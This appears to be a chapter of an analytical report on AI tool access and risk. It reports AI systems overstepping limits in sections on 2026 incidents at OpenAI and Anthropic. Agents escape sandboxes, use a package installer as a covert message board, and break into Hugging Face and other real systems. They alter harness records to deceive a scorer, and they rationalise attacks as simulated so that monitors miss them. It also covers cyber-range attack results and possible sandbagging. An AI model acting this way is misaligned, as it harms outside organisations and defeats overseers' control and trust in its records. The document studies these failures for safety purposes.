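
The adapted harness makes outside oversight harder. ARC Prize can read the notes that a model writes in the standard harness, but it can't read the private reasoning that the adapted one preserves. Astra played far better when more of its memory was hidden from the testers. A reviewer who looked only at lists of tools would also miss the difference between the harnesses, because both would list the same tools.

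A high score doesn't require the internet either. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness, though the two results may come from different sets of games.

### Tools that a model makes for itself

ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which gave it a sandbox where it could run its own code. The model wrote a new set of programs for each game to read the board, simulate the rules, search for solutions and plan. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding a route, then added programs for handling combat, handling patrols and comparing its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize saw no evidence that the model tried to break out of the sandbox.

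These programs help explain why tools improve results even on tasks that seem to require only thought. One reason is that code calculates exactly. If a model keeping track of a game without code gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A correct program doesn't make such slips, however long the game lasts. Programs and saved files also serve as memory, since the model can run a rule it has already worked out instead of deriving it again.

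Tools for looking things up add something different, because they supply facts that no amount of reasoning could produce, such as today's exchange rate.

Checking can add even more. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts. If it can't tell which attempts succeeded, making ten of them helps little, because it still has to choose one. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the model needs only one success, and the chance of at least one in ten independent attempts is:

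1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Lean provides this kind of check for proofs, and Astra's comparison program did something similar for its picture of the maze. The gain disappears where no program can check whether an answer is good, as with advice on a tax reform.

Developers often change a model and its harness together, so it is hard to tell which one produced an improvement. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model in an updated harness completed a set of web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol in the existing one. A company already using Sol could not tell from this figure how much it would gain by updating only the harness. ARC Prize avoids this confusion by labelling every score with its harness. It also warns against comparing the PRO-LONG results directly with people's scores, because its human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

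### Zero Energy: three models with the same access

AISI gave different models the same access. It runs simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, in which an AI can attempt an attack without harming anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the range that simulates a small, weakly defended company.

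AISI then built harder ranges. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy's builders did not deliberately include one. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could discover and use a way in by itself.

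*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes an AISI test in which each model started on a Linux computer connected to the network, with no login for the company's systems. Its task was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division, and it received no help beyond that objective.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
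| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded in all twelve runs, but that doesn't prove it would always succeed. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so the results are compatible with a model that fails one run in five.

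Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be at a real company with the same network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, a common practice that AISI says is meant to measure the most a model can do. Automated protection software was running, but there was no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One group of Windows security features was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. AISI had also meant the models to take over some outward-facing computers before they could reach the protected ones, but a misconfigured router let them skip that stage.

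Other conditions probably made the task harder. The network had no real users, who might have made mistakes, and none of the neglected old systems that many companies still run. It also had no cloud services, which most companies use, so the same task could be easier or harder on their networks.

The test's most important gap is probably that it had no defenders. An attack that takes 15 hours gives an alert team time to notice something odd and disconnect the affected machines. How often a team would manage this against GPT-6.2 Astra is unknown.

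Tests by another evaluator, Irregular, also had more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is a large improvement, but it falls far short of Astra's unbroken success on Zero Energy.

Comparing the three models is more informative than the success rate alone. All three started with the same affordances, but Sol achieved nothing that counted, while both Astra models took control. Suppose a company gave Sol this kind of access because Sol had failed such a test, and later replaced it with Astra. The company's AI would have gone from being unable to take over the research network to being able to do it for less than the price of an office chair. If only new tools could trigger a review, there would be no review, because nobody had added a tool.

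Both Astra models also extended their own access to tools by building or repairing what they needed during the attack. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". If a network's designers can misjudge what today's models will do with a connection to it, they would probably misjudge a superintelligence by more.

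Owners can also limit computing power. In earlier tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to its cap of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a much lower cap would have stopped the typical run before it succeeded. But owners would have to keep lowering such a cap, because the median number of tokens needed to succeed fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

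### A laboratory that runs a model's designs

Action tools can also reach into the physical world. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported an experiment in which GPT-5 directed Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins using the contents of cells instead of living cells. The work proceeded in rounds:

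1. GPT-5 designed a batch of reaction mixtures.
2. Software checked that the laboratory's equipment could carry out each design.
3. Robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each mixture produced.
4. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next batch.

Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best recipe cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40% compared with the previous best. OpenAI and Ginkgo showed this for one protein and one type of cell-free system, so the recipe may not work as well for others. People chose the goal, handled the chemicals and improved the laboratory's procedures.

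The software check replaced human approval of each design. Reviewing 36,000 mixtures at one minute each would have taken a person 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. But the software checked whether a design was feasible, not whether it was safe. It could reject a mixture that didn't fit in its container, for instance, but it didn't check what the mixture might be used for.

That was reasonable here because people had already restricted the task. A bad recipe for a harmless protein wastes some chemicals, so H, the harm left after repair, was small for almost anything GPT-5 was likely to design. A laboratory that let an AI order any DNA sequence and grow any organism would be a far more general tool, and checking feasibility would give no protection.

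Without the laboratory, GPT-5 could still have suggested recipes, and people could have tested them by hand. The robots mainly added speed and scale, giving the model thousands of results to learn from in each round. This only partly supports Gwern's argument that an AI learns more when it can choose its own experiments, because the study did not include an otherwise identical AI that had to learn from experiments someone else chose.

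### Which tools a more capable system could do without

Greater ability can make up for some missing tools. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, the best score rose from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the advantage of the adapted harness shrank from 37.2 points to 29.7. Part of that narrowing was inevitable because the score in the adapted harness was already close to its maximum, but a model that reasons better should also depend less on being able to look back at its earlier reasoning. A superintelligence might not need a calculator, a planner or a code interpreter for tasks where today's models need all of them, in which case its owners would gain little safety by withholding those tools.

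Other tools become more useful as the model improves. On Zero Energy, the network connection didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was enough for GPT-6.2 Astra to take control. The same should hold for a laboratory or a bank account. Withholding these tools prevents outcomes that a system can't bring about through intelligence alone, unless it persuades someone to act for it.

Intelligence also can't replace information that a system can't get. If a computer picks a password at random from 2^128 possibilities, nobody can deduce it by thinking harder. A superintelligence might instead look for a flaw in the software that checks the password, so the protection also depends on the rest of the system.

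Experiments are an intermediate case. GPT-5 needed results from thousands of mixtures to find a good one. In principle, 16 yes-or-no results could single out one of 36,000 mixtures if each result halved the possibilities, since 2^16 = 65,536. No real laboratory could design such perfect experiments, because measurements are noisy and experiments don't neatly rule out half the mixtures. A superintelligence would probably need more than 16 experiments and far fewer than 36,000, but the GPT-5 result doesn't show where in that range it would fall. A limit on the number of experiments that is strict for today's models might therefore be generous for a superintelligence.

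Tests of a superintelligence would also be harder to interpret. A score shows only that a system can do at least that well. A poor harness can hide a system's abilities, as happened with Sol, and Mowshowitz warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may sometimes underperform on purpose. A superintelligence that understood why people were testing it would have more opportunity to do so. If it failed Zero Energy, its owners couldn't conclude that a network connection was safe.

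AISI asked its models to break in, so Zero Energy is evidence about R(T), not P, the probability that a model would attack a network without being asked. Evidence on P includes cases from 2026 in which models entered real systems that nobody meant them to attack.

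## OpenAI in 2026: agents reach the internet and the company suspends tool use

The largest of these cases began in July 2026 with a security test at OpenAI. The company had tried to isolate agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September another OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot during training, and the company suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

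Two detailed accounts of the July events appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI granted in July

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that it got in. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail.

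Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. OpenAI allowed one outside connection, to a service on the company's network from which agents could install software packages. The service had internet access because it had to download the packages, so the arrangement was safe only if agents could do nothing with the service except install software.

OpenAI had run the tests without several safeguards that apply to its customers' agents. It had turned off the filters that block hacking because the tests were meant to measure how well the models could hack. The tests also ran without ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions, or the automated reviewer that checks an agent's actions. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's private reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests.

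METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which later made no progress on Zero Energy. METR understood that OpenAI had not built the research model to misbehave. Researchers sometimes build models that way to study bad behaviour.

### How separate agents came to work together

Agents had been finding ways around their isolation since the spring. On 12 May, during training, one left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May another used the service to reach the internet. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and OpenAI's security team repaired and rebuilt it, which also erased the agents' messages. The people leading the repair did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate, although another team had seen signs of it in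 late May.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that some agents had also posted 18,000 messages on a public German wiki under 3,700 names. People had this evidence of the problem weeks before the break-in, but it did not lead to a security response that could have prevented it. SiliconANGLE quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question".

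OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. The next day, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the rebuilt package service, so it left a request for help where they would see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

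About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget took over the first agent's research. It began to assign work to other agents, which passed some of it on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this agent.

### The break-in and who stopped it

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting it would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they had obtained the flag. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

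METR traces the attack on Hugging Face to this search, saying the agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions to the tasks. About 700 agents took part, so both explanations are probably partly right, and under either one the agents attacked Hugging Face to do well on the test.

The agents combined several weaknesses, some previously unknown, and ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. From 13 to 19 July they targeted OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI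 says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

| Date in July | What ended or exposed the attack |
|---|---|
| 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at once, for reasons METR could not establish |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity, and staff begin to stop the tests |
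| 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI linked the attack to its agents nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had already shut them out by then.

### An installer that worked as a message board

Stix and colleagues' distinction between affordances and permissions applies well to the package service. The agents had permission to install software, but the service also gave them an unintended affordance, a place to leave text that other agents could read. A reviewer with a list of the agents' tools would have seen a narrow tool for fetching software. In practice, the agents had a general means of communication and, through further weaknesses, a route to the internet.

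T, the set of tools in a calculation of risk, should therefore include everything a system can reach, even things its owner doesn't call tools. OpenAI had tested this sandbox before using it, but testing can miss ways a system could use what it reaches. The permitted uses are easy to list, but a complete list of possible uses requires knowledge of flaws that nobody has found yet. In August OpenAI said it had reconfigured its research systems to remove shared services that might be vulnerable, which leaves fewer possible uses to identify.

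Some agents also learned to alter the harness, the part of the system that carries out tool calls, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. But the substitutions would also mislead a person who relied on the record, and would make any approval step that depended on it unreliable.

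This weakens the evidence about the incident itself. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler tampering. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI chose the period under review and could redact non-public information, though METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. The basic course of events is well supported, since OpenAI and METR agree on it, but the counts and the accounts of motive are less certain.

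### Tasks that the permitted tools could not do

ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 for which no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before July. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could make progress in their own sandboxes had less reason to look beyond them.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved by the intended method, which is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved. The difference probably arose because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so earlier models could get credit for some of these tasks by getting the flag another way.

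An agent can respond harmlessly to an impossible task by reporting that it is impossible, but these agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found that some pursued riskier strategies the more they reasoned about a task. Training had probably made this worse. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and training rewarded some of this behaviour.

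OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case of the same persistence. Staff had told a model to post its results only in Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the published instructions for its task said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI writes that previous models would have stopped when they reached such a limit.

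These cases complicate the advice to withhold tools. Removing a tool shrinks R(T), the set of outcomes a system can reach, but it may raise P, the probability of a harmful outcome, if the agent still has a task that needs the tool. An owner who removes internet access should also remove the tasks that depend on it, or accept "this can't be done" as an answer. OpenAI is now trying the second approach by rewarding models in training when they recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop.

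### How small discoveries added up

The message board let every agent use what any one of them had found. Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in requires three separate discoveries and that each agent has a 0.1% chance of making any given one. If 1,200 agents work in isolation, one of them has to make all three alone:

Chance that any agent succeeds = about 1,200 × 0.001³ = 0.0000012, or 1 in 830,000

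If they share their results, it is enough for someone in the group to make each discovery:

Chance that the group succeeds = (1 − 0.999^1,200)³ ≈ 0.70³ ≈ 34%

The agents' individual abilities are the same in both cases. Real discoveries aren't independent in this way, because agents running on the same model tend to have the same ideas. But the example shows why a test of a single agent can badly underestimate what a group can do.

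Sharing also made new kinds of experiments possible. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something for the others, and recruiters for these experiments looked for agents with little budget left. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The group also wasted much of its effort, and agents got in one another's way. They never found a general method of deceiving the scorer during the period METR studied.

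The agents passed on goals as well as discoveries. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no right to authorise it. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

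Better behaviour also offers less protection when there are many agents. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. If 1% of 20,000 agents would otherwise have tried, a hundredfold reduction lowers the expected number from 200 to 2. The chance that at least one tries is still 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. If that agent can leave messages for the other 19,999, some of them may try too.

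### The first suspension

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each remaining workload separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that for two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for what it does) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

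Besides the incident, another reason was OpenAI's early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical.

OpenAI then required monitoring wherever models at least as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It required monitoring of all tool use by Astra. Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

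OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By then, however, OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so they may do less well on a new incident.

### September: a model in training reaches a chatbot

OpenAI's new controls included barriers designed so that compromising one system would not be enough to reach the internet. Less than five weeks after the company described these controls, a model reached the internet again. The internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which also reports that a kill switch failed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes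 the model's limited access to a configuration error.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model used this access to contact a public chatbot. A chatbot is another AI system, which may be more capable at some tasks and may have tools of its own. A model that can send it text can therefore gain some use of tools that the model's owner never connected.

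OpenAI had relied on the training environment to keep the model off the internet. Any argument for the run's safety that assumed this isolation now had a false premise. On 28 September the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning on the most advanced, or frontier, models. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration. The September escape suggests that such a case needs to cover what a model could do if each barrier failed, as well as how likely the barrier is to hold.

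The suspension covered three activities:

- **Training**, in which a model may use tools many thousands of times while its behaviour is still changing.
- **Evaluation**, in which testers often give a model tools and remove its safeguards.
- **Tool-based use** of models that are already trained.

Inference means running a trained model. The third item covers inference with tools, but not inference that only produces text for someone to read. OpenAI thus treated tool access as the feature that made its most capable models too risky to run for the time being. The suspension is the closest any case in 2026 comes to the oracle proposal, although it was a brief emergency measure.

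### Government sites and other outside systems

OpenAI's pause coincided with disclosures about how its agents had behaved on US government websites over the summer. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that agents gathering data from the Department of Education found developer keys for accessing it, but collected only public information. Other agents went beyond their instructions by posting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The commission said that nobody had accessed non-public information, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

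The AI evaluator Transluce also said that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

The harm was slight, but the second case shows how easily a reading task can turn into action. The agents were supposed to find information, and they published it. They could not have done that with a tool that only returned search results. A general web connection lets an agent both read and publish, so its owner depends on the agent to only read.

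By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected to its agents, according to Reuters. Unauthorised activity can be much less serious than a break-in, so the agents did not necessarily break into all of these organisations. But the notifications show that the July attack was not an isolated lapse by otherwise reliable agents.

### Training without the internet

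OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. It had tightened security and barred internet access during the training of frontier models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company also resumed its own use of its most advanced models.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the agents' findings. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool many other companies use. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses in its own systems, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions. The skill that had made the July agents dangerous improved security in this case because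 people had assigned the attack and were waiting for the results.

The search can't show how many flaws remain. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

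The bar on internet access also covers only models in training, which may not yet have completed their safety training. Customers can still give released models a browser. Restricting unfinished models is sensible because they are harder to trust, but it means that a model may first access the live internet after its release.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives two details relevant to the events of September. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

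The switch takes thirty-five seconds from the moment someone gives the order, which is short compared with the five hours that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took. But the agents regained internet access on 8 July and OpenAI began stopping them only on 19 July, so a faster switch would have saved almost no time. Automatic detection matters more, and it has to recognise routes to the internet that its designers did not foresee.

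### Loss of control or a security failure

Transformer, an AI news publication, called the July incident "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control". OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and describes loss of control as possible with today's models. A milder reading is that OpenAI ran a hacking test with its safeguards off, left a hole in the sandbox, and then fixed the hole.

Good evidence supports the milder reading. OpenAI had effective safeguards and chose not to use them in these tests. Woodward, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, said the agent had not invented a completely new method of hacking, and that letting it get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the tests and lock away the research model. No published damage comes near Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for a bounded loss of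 control, so in their scheme this was a deviation. It also falls outside Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, because people regained control without extreme cost.

The milder reading explains the agents' conduct less well. A security hole explains how they could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them attacked it. Some people answered that the AI was only doing what it was told. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the same is true of the imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible. The defence is also inaccurate here, since the instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program, and several agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

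OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, but agents had a new message board within days. After the company strengthened its barriers in August, a model got past them in September. Anthropic's models also entered real systems during tests in 2026, which makes it harder to blame the incidents on one company's carelessness.

It is probably most accurate to say that OpenAI temporarily lost control of some of its agents. For eleven days in July it could not reliably direct them, and it did not know that it needed to shut them down, though it could have done so. This meets the definitions of loss of control given by the European Code and by Somani and colleagues, but it is far from a loss that people can't recover from. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, makes a similar distinction in Scientific American. He accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour that was far from what OpenAI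 intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

A superintelligence would probably not give its owners the same chance to recover. The July agents crashed a shared service, wrote their plans in messages that people could later read, and attacked another company to get around a check that did not exist. They tried to deceive a scorer but made little effort to hide their reasoning, which became the best evidence against them. A more capable system with the same persistence would be less likely to make these mistakes. It would also need fewer partners, since one system might make all the discoveries that these agents needed a message board and 70,000 messages to make.

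## Anthropic in 2026: web access during tests

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests, according to *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by McKerchar of the security company Sophos. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, and published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth case and judged the models' conduct more harshly in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Less serious cases involving ordinary websites followed in October, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

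### Four tests with an accidental connection

Each of the four tests gave Claude a fictional scenario, a target machine and a flag to retrieve from it, much like OpenAI's ExploitGym. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside testing partner that had built all four tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. The instructions did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

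The cases cover seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of work by a single copy of Claude.

| Model | What it did | What it made of its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise |
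| Internal research model | Broke into systems near its target, then stopped | Decided it was inside a copy of the whole internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database | Kept calling the internet a simulation |

Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. The model tried to solve its exercise by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and it spent most of its 1,881 actions on this. It needed an email address to publish the package, and it also looked for a phone number and for money to pay for one. Nobody had given it an email account or a means of payment, but its open internet connection let it look for both, and it obtained the email address.

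PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into the company's live database.

### What the models noticed

Early on, Mythos 5 nearly concluded that it was on the real internet. At its 81st action it wrote that PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real people, and then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. After that, it mostly interpreted new evidence to fit that conclusion. When the security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

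Mythos 5 was able to recognize evidence that a system was real. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident, one at a time and without the history, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to its plan, and edited the evidence to make it more obvious that the internet was real. Mythos 5 said that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. It dropped the original plan every time only when it was told outright that the machine it was dealing with was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

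The internal research model ended up on the internet while searching for its assigned target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It put more effort into establishing whether what it saw was real, but after a long series of checks it wrongly concluded that it was not. It then attacked neighbouring systems, which it took for other contestants' targets, until it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

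That restraint may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it a fresh and independent chance to stop, it would probably do so eventually:

Chance of stopping within 500 actions = 1 − 0.945^50 ≈ 94%

If a model that has carried on once tends to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know how correlated the model's decisions are.

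Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* concludes that an agent "can mistake ability for permission". Stix and colleagues call such an ability an affordance. When Anthropic replayed the run with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

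### Misaligned, but without a cover-up

In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it thought it should not have relied only on Claude's statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even where that could do harm.

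The replays are the best support for this revised view. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it thought the internet was a simulation, stronger signs that it was real should have held the model back, but they mostly didn't.

Anthropic found that Claude did not try to hide evidence of its actions, work with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. But when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at various points in the replayed run whether it might be doing real harm, it admitted the possibility only 13% of the time, and 27% of the time if told that the operators would not read the answer. When Anthropic followed an admission by asking why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Tools for reading its internal activity gave weak hints of doubts it had not expressed. The model's account of its own beliefs was therefore unreliable,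 though Anthropic found no evidence that it knew it was being misleading.

A model can get past a monitor without trying to hide anything. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's private reasoning after a run for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

Some outside commentators are more lenient. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that the test setup accidentally misled the models. McKerchar sees the same lesson as in OpenAI's case, which he had described as more about containment than about an attacker. Anthropic agrees that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

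At AISI, however, testers had deliberately switched on internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. The problem also extends beyond Claude and OpenAI's models. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

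### How quickly an instruction wears off

The instructions in the four tests contained no clear rule about which systems to leave alone, so the tests don't show Claude breaking one. Anthropic therefore replayed the Mythos 5 run from points close to harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder's effect depended on how recently the model had read it.

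| Turns the model had taken since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns is very little in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs what it was told. It saw the same pattern in the other two cases it studied closely.

A technical limit doesn't weaken in this way. A network with no route to the internet blocks the thousandth request just as it blocks the first. In these tests, the instructions described such a limit, but nobody had made sure that it existed. Technical limits can also have holes, as OpenAI's package service did, but testers can look for those before a run starts. It is hard to predict at which turn a model will stop following a written instruction.

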